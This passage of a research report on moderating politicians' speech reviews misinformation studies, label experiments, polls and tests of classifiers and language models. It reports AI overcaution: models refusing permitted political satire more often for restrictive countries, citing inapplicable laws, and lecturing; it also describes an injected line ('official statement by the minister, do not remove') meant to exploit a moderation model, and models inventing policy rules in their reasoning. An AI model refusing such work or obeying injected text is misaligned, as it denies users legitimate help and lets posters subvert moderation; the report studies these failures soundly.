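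A rating for a whole website doesn't show whether a particular article is true, or whether a legislator linked to it to endorse it or to attack it. Most links to unreliable sites also break no platform rule, so the study measures how much misleading material legislators share, not how many violations an exception would have to cover.

*When Do Parties Lie?* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) extended the comparison to 32 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. Radical-right populist parties were the most likely to spread misinformation, but right-wing politics in general did not explain the pattern. The American gap may therefore depend more on the kind of party than on the country.

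If one political side shares more misinformation, a platform that applies the same rule to everyone will penalise that side more. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* with 9,000 politically active Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in October 2020 and half a pro-Biden one. By mid-2021, Twitter had suspended the pro-Trump users 4.4 times as often as the pro-Biden users.

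The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when the researchers used quality ratings from a politically balanced group of ordinary people or from Republicans alone. Bias among professional fact-checkers therefore can't be the only explanation. A simulated policy of suspending people for sharing such links also affected conservatives more.

The study doesn't prove that Twitter was fair. Political allegiance and the sharing of low-quality news were so closely correlated that the researchers could not separate their effects, and Twitter may have suspended many of the accounts for other reasons. The unequal suspensions could therefore have occurred with or without bias. The sample consisted of ordinary users, whom Twitter could suspend without the extra review that officials get.

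Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found a similar gap when users, rather than fact-checkers, judge posts. In *Republicans Are Flagged More Often than Democrats for Sharing Misinformation on X's Community Notes*, they report that notes marked as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

An exception for officials would create the opposite imbalance. If one party's politicians break a rule more often, they will also receive more exemptions from it, even if reviewers treat both parties alike. Breaking down Meta's 20 allowances for politicians by party would therefore not reveal favouritism unless Meta also published how many posts from each party its staff had considered and refused.

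## Experiments and surveys on moderating politicians

Researchers can test whether a label changes people's minds by deciding at random who sees it. A platform's own figures can't show this, because nobody knows what readers would have thought without the label. Experiments can also show what people would do with a harmful post if the decision were theirs, although the most popular choice may not be what a platform ought to do.

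### What people would remove

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 Americans to act as moderators in late 2021. They used a conjoint experiment, in which every invented case combines several details and a computer picks each detail at random. Seven details varied:

- the person behind the account
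- that person's political side
- the number of followers
- the topic of the misinformation
- whether it was completely false or only misleading
- whether this was a first or a repeated offence
- what happened as a result

Each respondent judged 16 cases, four each on election denial, opposition to vaccines, Holocaust denial and climate change denial. For each case, they decided whether to remove the posts and whether to leave the account alone, issue a warning, or suspend it temporarily or indefinitely. Because the details of the cases were assigned at random, cases with severe consequences were otherwise much like cases with none, so if respondents removed posts more often in the severe cases, severity was the reason.

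Most respondents removed the posts on every topic, from 58% of decisions on climate change denial to 69% on election denial and 71% on Holocaust denial. They were less willing to suspend accounts, which they did in 35% to 51% of decisions, depending on the topic. The details that mattered most had these effects, in percentage points:

| Change in the case | Removing the posts | Suspending the account |
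|---|---|---|
| Climate change denial becomes Holocaust denial | +13 | +16 |
| No consequences become severe ones | +9 | +19 |
| A first offence becomes a repeated one | +4 | +17 |

In the election cases, the severe outcome was a violent demonstration in which five people died. A peaceful demonstration made no difference compared with no consequences, which is reasonable, since most respondents didn't think it was very harmful. Repetition mattered far more for accounts than for posts. That is also reasonable, because we can learn more from a person's record about what they will do next than about the post in question.

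The details about the account had little effect overall, but the near-zero average for follower count combines opposite effects in two groups. Respondents who put free expression first were less likely to remove posts from accounts with more than a million followers than from accounts with fewer than 100,000, while those who put stopping misinformation first were more likely to remove them. The first group seems to have thought that a large audience adds more to a post's value than to its harm, and the second that it adds more to the harm.

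Respondents were no harsher on accounts from the opposing party, though independents suspended Democrats' accounts more often. Democrats removed more posts than Republicans did, regardless of who had posted them. Disagreement about facts could explain part of this gap, since 84% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Trump. But the gap remained when Kozyreva and colleagues looked only at respondents with accurate beliefs, so the two parties also seem to value free expression differently.

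The study is better evidence about harm than about public-interest exceptions. None of the seven details covered what voters would learn from seeing the post, so respondents never had to weigh that information against the damage. They also knew what the damage was, whereas a reviewer who sees the minister's clip the night before an election has to guess how many people will miss the vote.

### The same words from different speakers

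Researchers could most cleanly test an exception for officials by showing people the same rule-breaking post and telling half of them that a minister wrote it and the other half that an unknown user did. Few such experiments exist, and researchers have more often varied the message or its target.

Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed invented social media posts based on real cases of hate speech to 2,622 Germans and Americans. People judged the posts mainly by the type and severity of the message, and less by the context. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed people in 10 countries a hateful post based on an example from X's guidelines, and varied the group it attacked. Support for intervention was widespread and the target made very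 little difference, but the post was presumably a clear violation. American experiments in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* found much less support for removing toxic posts, so the choice of example probably matters a good deal.

These results suggest that many people would judge the minister's insult first by how bad it is. They don't show whether people would then be more or less lenient because the speaker is a minister. Reviewing earlier work, Theocharis and colleagues say that views on removing misinformation often depend on who shares it, unlike the views on hate speech in these results.

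Some polls come closer by asking the same question about different kinds of people. The Washington Times (2019) reported an American poll on whether social media companies should penalise people who share offensive content. The poll was published weeks after Clegg announced Facebook's presumption in favour of politicians. For the US president, 36% wanted a temporary suspension and 38% a ban. The answers for politicians, business leaders, journalists and film stars were nearly identical. These results suggest support for equal treatment, though people who answer the same question about several occupations in a row may just want to be consistent.

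Morning Consult's *Social Media Users Think Politicians Should Pay Heavy Price* (2020) shows how an average can mislead. In May 2020, 37% of 2,044 American social media users said a platform should ban the president for spreading false information about the coronavirus, and 38% said the same of politicians. Republicans, however, were much more forgiving of the president:

| Would ban for false coronavirus information | The president | A politician |
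|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 47% | 45% |
| Republicans | 23% | 35% |

The president at the time was Donald Trump, who was promoting an unproven treatment on Twitter. Naming the office brought him to mind for Republicans, and their support for a ban fell by 12 points. Any poll about "politicians" has the same problem, though less visibly, because each respondent chooses whom to imagine.

### Whether notices change what people believe

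In a national survey experiment after the 2018 American midterm elections, Montgomery, Nyhan, Reifler and other researchers found that politicians' unfounded claims of fraud reduced trust in the election system. The case for leaving such claims up behind a notice depends partly on how much of this harm the notice prevents.

*Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* describes an experiment in which 1,078 Americans rated four tweets where Trump falsely alleged fraud in the 2020 election. Half saw the tweets with Twitter's "disputed" tags and half without. The tags had no clear overall effect on the 290 Trump voters. They didn't affect Biden voters either, who already rejected nearly all the claims. People who had voted for someone else or not at all believed the tweets slightly less with the tags.

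Among Trump voters who knew a lot about politics, the tags apparently made the claims *more* believable, by 0.32 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Belief also rose, by 0.36, among Trump voters who had doubted that there was mass fraud. The researchers urged caution about the first result because they had few Trump voters to divide into groups, and it fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. They were more confident that the tags became less effective as Trump voters' political knowledge increased. Kreps, Kriner and Christenson (2020), in *When Twitter fact-checks Trump’s tweets, it polarizes Americans even more*, also concluded that fact-checking Trump backfired.

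Fuller corrections have worked much better. Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018), in *Does truth matter to voters?*, tested 370 Australians with real statements by Malcolm Turnbull, then the right-wing prime minister, or Bill Shorten, then the left-wing opposition leader. Shorten, for example, had claimed that nine in ten Australians spent more than 90 minutes a day commuting. The fact-check gave the true figure, less than two in ten, and its source.

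Participants rated their belief in each statement before and after reading the fact-checks. Belief in the false statements fell sharply, and the fact-checks explained 62% of the variation that the other factors left over (partial eta squared = 0.62). Afterward, supporters of the politician believed the false statements no more than opponents did.

These experiments differ in several ways, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The Australian fact-checks ran to at least 41 words and gave evidence, and participants couldn't click past them for seven seconds. Twitter only tagged claims as disputed. Few people's political identity depends on average commuting times, whereas by December 2020 believing that the election was stolen was close to a test of loyalty. A false voting date is more like the commuting figure. It would be easy to correct in a sentence, and the minister's supporters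 have a strong reason to want the correction, since they are the people most likely to act on the error.

A notice's effect also depends on its wording and form. *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* summarises earlier experiments in which the tag "rated false" reduced belief in fake headlines more than "disputed" did. Tags on tweets about vaccines did not change beliefs, but covers that hid the tweet until the reader clicked reduced its perceived accuracy. X's notice on officials' posts is a cover of this kind, but it does not include a correction.

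In another of those experiments, putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. This is a problem for Meta's exemption of politicians from fact-checking, because readers who learn that false posts get labels may take the lack of a label on a minister's post as a sign that somebody checked it.

*Would I lie to you?*, a British study of political misinformation, describes the well-established finding that people who read a false claim and then a correction still believe the claim more than people who never saw it. Labels can also affect sharing without affecting belief. *Twitter's Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, by Lees, McCarter and Sarno, found in a convenience sample of 318 Americans that "disputed" tags made Democrats and independents less willing to share fake news, but had no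 effect on Republicans' sharing or on any group's beliefs. Labels may also reduce belief without preventing a post from spreading. Trump's labelled tweets spread widely, but *Do Twitter Warning Labels Work?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, points out that the labels may still have made readers trust the tweets less.

### Whether corrections cost politicians support

Voters can accept that a politician got a fact wrong and still vote for that politician, so Aird and colleagues measured support separately. Their measure combined how likely participants were to vote for the politician, how warmly they felt toward the politician and how accurate they thought the politician generally was.

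Participants who saw fact-checks of four false and four true statements didn't change their support for the politician, but those who saw fact-checks of four false statements and only one true one became less supportive, even of a politician from their own side. Their feelings towards the politician fell from 0.48 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an American follow-up with statements by Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, the same mix lowered feelings only from 0.45 to 0.43. Aird and colleagues suggest that the drop may have been smaller because American politics is more polarised and Americans' feelings about politicians they didn't support were already near the bottom of the scale.

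This is relevant to Clegg's argument that a company which corrects politicians takes part in the contest. A single label probably wouldn't lose the minister many votes. But platforms label false posts and don't certify true ones, so a politician who gets many labels is closer to the four-to-one condition than to the balanced one. Those labels could reduce the politician's support, at least in a country like Australia. Whether that is interference or voters learning something relevant depends on how accurate the labels are and how fairly the company chooses posts.

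Both Australian measures were taken immediately after participants saw the fact-checks, which they could not avoid reading. Outside an experiment, many of the minister's supporters would never see the correction, and the effect on those who did might fade before the election.

### What surveys find about rules for officials

*Seeing Rising Election Misinformation, Americans Say Social Media Platforms May Bear Responsibility* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2024) reports an October 2024 YouGov survey of 1,089 American voters. The survey asked whether companies should be stricter with politicians, influencers and media figures than with ordinary users over false claims of election fraud, "because of their outsized influence". Overall, 72% said yes, including 83% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans.

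That is a large majority, but the question helped produce it. It gave a reason for saying yes and none for saying no, and it didn't offer a looser standard as an answer. It also grouped senators with influencers and covered only one kind of falsehood, days before a presidential election. The result might well have been different if the question had begun by mentioning voters' need to know what candidates say.

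The same voters were more cautious about penalties. For public figures who spread false claims about elections, 56% supported warning labels, 36% temporary suspensions, 34% reduced visibility and 30% permanent bans. Contrary to Meta's exemption, 61% wanted companies to prioritize fact-checking political figures' posts. Another 26% wanted equal treatment, and 13% thought fact-checking political figures could interfere with free expression.

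Polls from 2025 covered false or harmful posts in general. YouGov's *Social Media and Free Speech* (2025) surveyed 1,156 American adult citizens in January, just after Meta announced its looser rules. Asked which would be worse, 62% chose "A piece of harmful content is not removed" and 25% chose "A piece of unharmful content is removed". Taken literally, these answers imply that most respondents would want platforms to remove some posts that are less than 50% likely to be harmful. But the question doesn't mention harmful content that the public needs to see, which is the only kind an exception protects. On a separate question, 54% thought companies gave priority to influential people's requests when reviewing flagged posts.

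For false information, 33% of respondents thought deleting posts was the best response, while 36% preferred adding context, mostly from independent fact-checkers. Removal had more support for health claims. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025) reported that 72% of Americans found it acceptable for platforms to remove inaccurate public health information.

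A company can learn from majorities like these which rules people will accept, but majority support doesn't make a rule right. In the YouGov survey, 53% said a site should remove "An image of a swastika". A site that applied this rule literally would take down history documentaries and news reports about neo-Nazis. Most respondents probably imagined someone using the symbol to promote hatred, not a newspaper showing it. People who would remove a minister's insult may likewise not be thinking of the reporter who quotes it.

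Opinion can also move with the party in power. *Declining Support for Policing Online Falsities Buttresses an Executive Order* (Calvert, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center survey of 5,123 Americans from early in Trump's second term. In it, 51% said the US government should restrict false information online, "even if it limits freedom of information", down from 55% two years earlier. Democrats' support had dropped from 70% to 58%, while Republicans' had stayed about the same. Democrats may have become less keen on restrictions because Trump now ran the government, although the survey can't confirm that.

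### What people want from AI systems

Pollsters have asked more about who should control AI tools than about how an assistant should answer. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports that most people in eight countries wanted the companies to be responsible for content policies. The question covered generative AI tools, social media and search engines. FIRE (2025), an American free-speech group, reported that 81% of voters in its poll were concerned that governments would abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism of elected officials. This result is weak evidence about refusals because it concerns regulation, and FIRE campaigns on the issue.

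Search engines are a closer comparison because they also respond to a user's request. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023), 58% of respondents supported removing misleading results and 30% opposed it. They split almost evenly on removing offensive results, with 43% in favour and 41% against. Informing users was more popular than removing either kind of result. The minister's clip is both misleading and offensive. Translating it with a note about the voting date would follow the most popular approach.

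People may also be willing to accept a correction from an AI tool. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), participants saw eight posts, half of them false, with warnings attributed to other users, the platform, fact-checkers or an AI tool. Every kind of warning reduced trust in the false posts, and the AI warnings worked slightly better than the others. However, the posts weren't by politicians, and a minister's supporters might be more likely to dismiss an assistant that contradicted the minister.

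A more useful survey would ask separately about translating an official's hateful post, fact-checking a false one, and writing a new one in the official's style. It would also ask half the respondents about a politician they support and half about one they oppose.

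## Tests of classifiers and assistants on political speech

A moderation system will leave up a newspaper's copy of the minister's clip, and an assistant will translate it for a reader, only if the software can tell repeating an insult from making one. Researchers have tested classifiers on this distinction since at least 2020. They have more often tested assistants on a different task, criticising officials.

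### Why classifiers confuse quotation with endorsement

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech classifiers on 3,728 short English test cases in 29 categories. Eighteen categories cover different ways of expressing hate, and 11 contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. The researchers chose the categories by reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that the system flags people even when they are "quoting someone, calling that person out".

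One group has 173 sentences that quote hate in order to denounce it, for example by calling it hurtful to say that some group are scum. The classifiers did badly on these:

| Classifier | Dehumanising statements caught | Denunciations correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| First research model (BERT) | 91% | 27% |
| Second research model (BERT) | 81% | 33% |
| Perspective (Google) | 99% | 16% |
| SiftNinja (Two Hat) | 10% | 80% |

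Perspective, which many platforms used, flagged 146 of the 173 denunciations as hate. SiftNinja flagged far fewer of them, but only because it flagged little of anything. A company that compared the two on wrongful removals alone would have chosen SiftNinja, which missed nine in ten dehumanising statements.

These classifiers are old now, and the test sentences have no author, so the test can't show how a classifier would treat a minister's words. The reasons for the failure are still relevant. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, point out that researchers usually collect training examples by searching for keywords associated with harmful content, then ask people a question such as whether the text contains hateful language. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it does contain hateful language, so it can easily get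 the same label as an attack. Such quotations are also much rarer than attacks, so a classifier that ignores the difference can still score well on average.

Gligorić and colleagues tested newer models on 1,826 pairs, each a hateful or false statement and a reply challenging it. The two texts in a pair shared a run of 3.4 words on average. When asked directly whether a reply used the harmful language or only mentioned it, GPT-4 wrongly answered "used" for 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked whether the reply was itself hate or misinformation, its error rates were lower, at 9% and 10%. It wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, compared with 5% of those it had recognised as mentions.

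GPT-4 flagged replies to misinformation more often when they contained quotation marks (25%) than when they didn't (10%). The quotation marks may not have caused the difference, because people tend to quote word for word when the original is especially harsh. Judging from the percentages, only about 20 of these replies appear to have had quotation marks.

The models also made more mistakes when a reply to misinformation disagreed subtly than when it used words such as "fake" and "lying". This is more worrying for newspapers, because a news report that calmly states what the minister said and gives the correct voting date also disagrees subtly. A classifier with this weakness would be more likely to wrongly flag that report than an angry reply.

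Gligorić and colleagues reduced the errors by explaining the difference between use and mention in GPT-4's instructions, giving examples, and telling it to reason step by step before answering. The share of replies to hate that GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate it caught fell from 80% to 77.6%. If replies and hateful posts were equally common, the change would prevent about three wrongful flags for each additional hateful post missed. The researchers also warned that people can use mentions to hide their own views. A minister who says "people are telling me that this minority are criminals" is technically reporting what others say, and a classifier that excuses every mention would allow the statement.

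Commercial services had similar problems. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with about five million queries. The services relied heavily on group names to predict hate. They flagged too many replies to hate and too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and they missed too much hate expressed through hints and coded language. Such a service may miss a minister's veiled insult to a minority but flag a citizen who spells out what the minister meant. At least two of the versions tested date from 2023, so current ones may do better.

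### Language models as moderators

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky to test models that read a written policy. The researchers labelled all the posts under Bluesky's rules and measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system catches most violations and few of its flags are wrong.

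On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 and Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Bluesky's system flagged nothing incorrectly but caught only 12% of the violations. Gemini caught 67%, but only 55% of its flags were correct. Only 27 of the posts broke a rule, so these percentages are based on few cases, but they fit the earlier arithmetic on rare violations.

The more useful finding for public-interest exceptions is that models can make use of ones written into a policy. With only the names and definitions of the violations, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the flags and improved F1 by up to 25%.

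Models don't all use exceptions in the same way. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which of the 177 rules in Bluesky's policy they had relied on. Gemma never cited half of them. When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two platforms could therefore give different models the same exception for officials and still moderate noticeably differently. Meta's policy is about 26,000 words long, compared with about 3,000 for Bluesky's, which gives a model many more chances to overlook the relevant exception.

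None of the models flagged any of another 1,000 posts from verified organisations, including news media and governments. This is reassuring about ordinary news, but the researchers had also judged all of the posts harmless, so the set included none that would need an exception, such as a minister's insult.

Reclaimed slurs are a closer comparison, because the same word can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the community. Across all the slurs, the models' agreement with these labellers ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

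Chance and Chang then added a sentence to the hate speech policy for Google's ShieldGemma, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. This is very similar to writing in an exception for officials. ShieldGemma's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, as intended, but also by 0.06 for abusive ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Adding definitions made the results worse for two other models, Llama 3 and WildChat.

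The study tested models from GPT-4o's generation, and newer ones would probably do better. Its instructions explained what reclaiming a slur means but added no facts about who had written each post. A platform usually knows much more about the author when the account belongs to a minister.

### Giving a classifier the speaker and the context

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of freely available models that label content under a policy given as input. OpenAI recommends them where developers have too few examples to train a classifier, where the subject is highly nuanced, and where speed matters less than good, explainable labels. Newsworthiness fits this description well, since Meta grants far too few newsworthiness allowances to train a classifier on.

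A platform could supply the missing context by attaching a short record to each post:

- whether the account belongs to an official, a news organisation or neither
- whether the account is asserting the words or quoting them, and from whom
- the headline, caption or conversation around the words
- whom the words are about
- whether an election is close

Under the policy, the model would then decide separately whether the post breaks a rule and, if so, whether it might qualify for an exception. If it decides yes on both, the platform would hold the post for human review. Separating these decisions matters because the exception affected ShieldGemma's judgement of whether there was a violation. It also means that the platform's records still show the minister's insult as a violation, even if the post stays up.

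A platform can look up whether an account belongs to a minister, so a few lines of ordinary code could hold a minister's flagged post under an exception like X's. A language model is needed to tell whether a newspaper is quoting the minister or agreeing, because only the content shows which.

The published evidence covers how well these models follow policies in general. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which each model received several policies at once and got credit only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so 46% of the time, and the much bigger GPT-5 did so 43% of the time. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. But an exception adds at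 least one more judgement that has to be right. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 91.3% on a test with finely divided categories, for a small classifier that also takes its criteria in plain language. Neither test varied the speaker or the surrounding context while keeping the words the same, so neither shows that the attached record would work.

Anyone can also try to exploit the exception by writing "official statement by the minister, do not remove" inside a post. The platform therefore has to keep its own record of the speaker separate from the post's text, and the model has to rely only on that record. OpenAI tested a related ability with user messages designed to make its models say something that higher-ranking instructions prohibited. The attempts failed 73% of the time against the larger model and 51% against the smaller one, and both models did somewhat worse than the general-purpose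 models they were built from. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, for which the models aren't intended, so the figures for moderation could differ. The results are still a good reason to have ordinary code check the account.

OpenAI also warns that a model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that don't match the policy it was given. A reviewer who reads "qualifies under the exception for candidates" should check that the policy contains that exception. To save computation, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its policy-reading model examines. A platform that copied this would need the small classifiers to forward officials' posts to the policy-reading model instead of removing them.

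### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

The best recent test of assistants on political speech, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), examined whether models are less willing to criticise leaders in countries that punish such criticism. It applies to whether an assistant would help the citizen write a reply to the minister's clip, but not to whether it would translate the clip.

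The Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. It chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each, it used four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

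Two of the seven prompts asked for critical material. One mentioned a protest in the country and asked for a flyer critiquing the target, and the other asked for a limerick satirising the target. Three more asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for a justification of violence or a violent satirical poem. The Board sent each request five times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary, and collected 13,524 responses.

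A flyer or poem that was neutral or full of praise counted as a refusal. This rule is sensible, since neither kind of response gives a user the satire they asked for. Software sorted the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

The models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. A statistical model that allowed for differences between the AI models, countries and targets put the odds of refusal at 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries. The plausible range ran from 2.8 to 27 times, so the direction is much more certain than the size. The average also hides very large differences between models:

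| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often, but at similar rates for the permissive places and the others. Llama 4 Maverick fulfilled every request about the permissive places and refused nearly a third of the requests about the others. A user in Britain who tried Llama only on British politicians would not see this difference. Google's two models also behaved very differently from each other, so knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how it will behave.

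The refusals were often inconsistent with their stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, and one refusal included the sentence "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But the model wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia, where that law doesn't apply.

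Local law alone does not easily explain the results for Taiwan, which protects political speech well but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 83% of requests for critical material about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 48% for the other permissive places. The models may be reacting to how sensitive a country's politics seem, and laws against criticism may be only one reason they seem sensitive.

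#### Opinions and violence

The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries. When they did answer, their answers were more likely to favor supporting the authorities in permissive countries, but less likely to find good reasons to protest in restrictive ones. The models' reasoning offers an explanation for this apparent conflict. Of 232 answers against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive countries. The answers apparently confused whether a protest is justified with whether it is safe. Someone planning to protest in Brisbane against a foreign government faces little of that danger but still needs to know whether the protest is justified.

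DeepSeek-V3 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 opinions it gave about them. On average, the models refused more than 90% of requests involving violence for both groups of countries, though Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused only about 73%.

#### Possible causes and limits

The Oversight Board couldn't determine why the models behaved as they did, but it suggests three possible sources: associations in the training text, later training that teaches a model how to behave, and deliberate restrictions. It thinks the more consistent behaviour, such as the refusals about violence, probably comes from the later training, and that some of the differences between countries come from weaker associations in the text. This is plausible, since a model trained on many accounts of people going to prison for insulting the Thai king may treat any insult to him as dangerous, even if nobody decided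 that it should. Two models refused none of the requests for flyers and poems, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

The study used only two prompts for critical material, both in English, and covered only ten places. It tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' safety filters turned off, so the filters can't have caused the refusals, but the results don't show what users of ChatGPT or another finished product would see. Newer models, such as Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, were available by September, and the percentages may not apply to them. Meta funds the Board through a trust, and one of the ten models was Meta's, but the Board commissioned an outside review and says that Meta had no role in the research.

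The study shows that changing the name in an otherwise identical request can change whether a model complies, so it is reasonable to suspect that naming the speaker could also affect a translation. But the results don't directly show how models translate. A model that refuses to write a flyer against Xi Jinping might still translate his speeches accurately, because translating doesn't require it to criticise anyone. Another model might mock any leader on request but refuse to repeat a leader's slur.

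### When developers grade their own models

Developers also test their models' political neutrality, as in the OpenAI evaluation mentioned earlier. Anthropic's November 2025 test gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides and compares the answers. Each company mainly used one of its own models as the grader, which could have inflated the scores of its other models.

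*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models from six developers against the published behaviour rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models from those three companies graded the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly favoured their own answers when applying their own company's rules, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded Anthropic's models more harshly than the other graders did. This is some evidence that self-grading can distort a score in either direction.

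The choice of rules and questions is probably a bigger problem than favouritism in grading, which a grader from another company can correct for. Changing the grader doesn't make up for questions the test leaves out. For example, a model that refused equally to translate hateful remarks by politicians on the left and the right would get full marks on a test that measured only even-handedness.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that models often broke their own developers' rules, even when the developer's own model graded the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules in 84% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's in 64%. GPT-4.1 scored below its own average on avoiding political manipulation, but OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions and at refusing without lecturing. Many of Claude's refusals were long and included comments a user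 could find judgemental. The models are old and the researchers chose prompts to produce a range of good and bad answers, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

### A paired test with the same statement and different speakers

None of the tests described here involves asking an assistant to quote, translate or fact-check an official's hateful or false statement. A fairly simple experiment could do this by keeping the statement the same and changing only the speaker.

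Each statement would appear in four versions, with the user attributing it to a government minister, an opposition candidate, a private person, or nobody. The assistant would then have to translate the statement, quote it in a short news report, summarise it, or check whether it is true. A fifth task, writing a new statement in the same style, would serve as a comparison, because an assistant has good reason to refuse it.

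If researchers test a model with real statements, it may recognise them and identify the speaker, whatever the prompt says. If they invent statements and attribute them to a real minister, they are spreading false quotations, and a good assistant might object to that. It is probably best to use mostly invented statements attributed to an unnamed minister, plus a smaller set of real ones, each presented in one version with its true speaker and in another with no speaker. The test should also include harmless statements, to show whether a model becomes more cautious about ministers in general.

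Counting refusals wouldn't be enough, because an assistant that translates a slur as "criticism" hasn't refused but has misled the reader. Bilingual graders should judge whether the translation kept the insult's full strength, whether the assistant corrected a false voting date, and whether it lectured the user. Someone would need to remove the speaker's name from the answers before grading so that the graders don't know whom the prompt named.

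The analysis would compare the versions of each statement with each other. As a hypothetical example, take 400 hateful statements, each translated once as a minister's and once as a private person's:

| | Private version translated | Private version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Minister version translated** | 340 | 10 |
| **Minister version refused** | 30 | 20 |

The assistant refused 12.5% of the minister versions and 7.5% of the private ones. The 360 statements that it treated alike say nothing about the effect of the speaker. The evidence is in the other 40. If the speaker made no difference, these should split about evenly, 20 each way. The standard check, McNemar's test, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

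(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tries. Because a model may respond differently to the same request each time, the researchers should also repeat each request several times, as the Board did, and compare the refusal rates for each statement.

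The best result would be a full translation whoever the speaker was. A model that refused to translate ministers more often than other speakers would withhold the statements voters most need to understand. If it refused ministers less often, it would be making an exception for officials that its developer may never have written, and users could exploit it.

Running the test with the product's filters on and off would show which layer caused a refusal. The researchers should also vary the language and what the assistant knows about the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that an assistant's answer can depend on who is asking, unlike a newspaper's text, which is the same for every reader.

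Researchers could test classifiers with the same statements, but the right answers would differ. Under an exception like X's, a classifier that receives the speaker and context should produce these results:

| Version of the post | Breaks the hate rule? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The minister makes the insult | Yes | Hold for a person |
| A private user makes the same insult | Yes | Ordinary enforcement |
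| A private user makes it and claims to be the minister | Yes | Ordinary enforcement, plus an impersonation check |
| A newspaper quotes the minister to report it | No | Leave up |
| A citizen quotes the minister to condemn it | No | Leave up |

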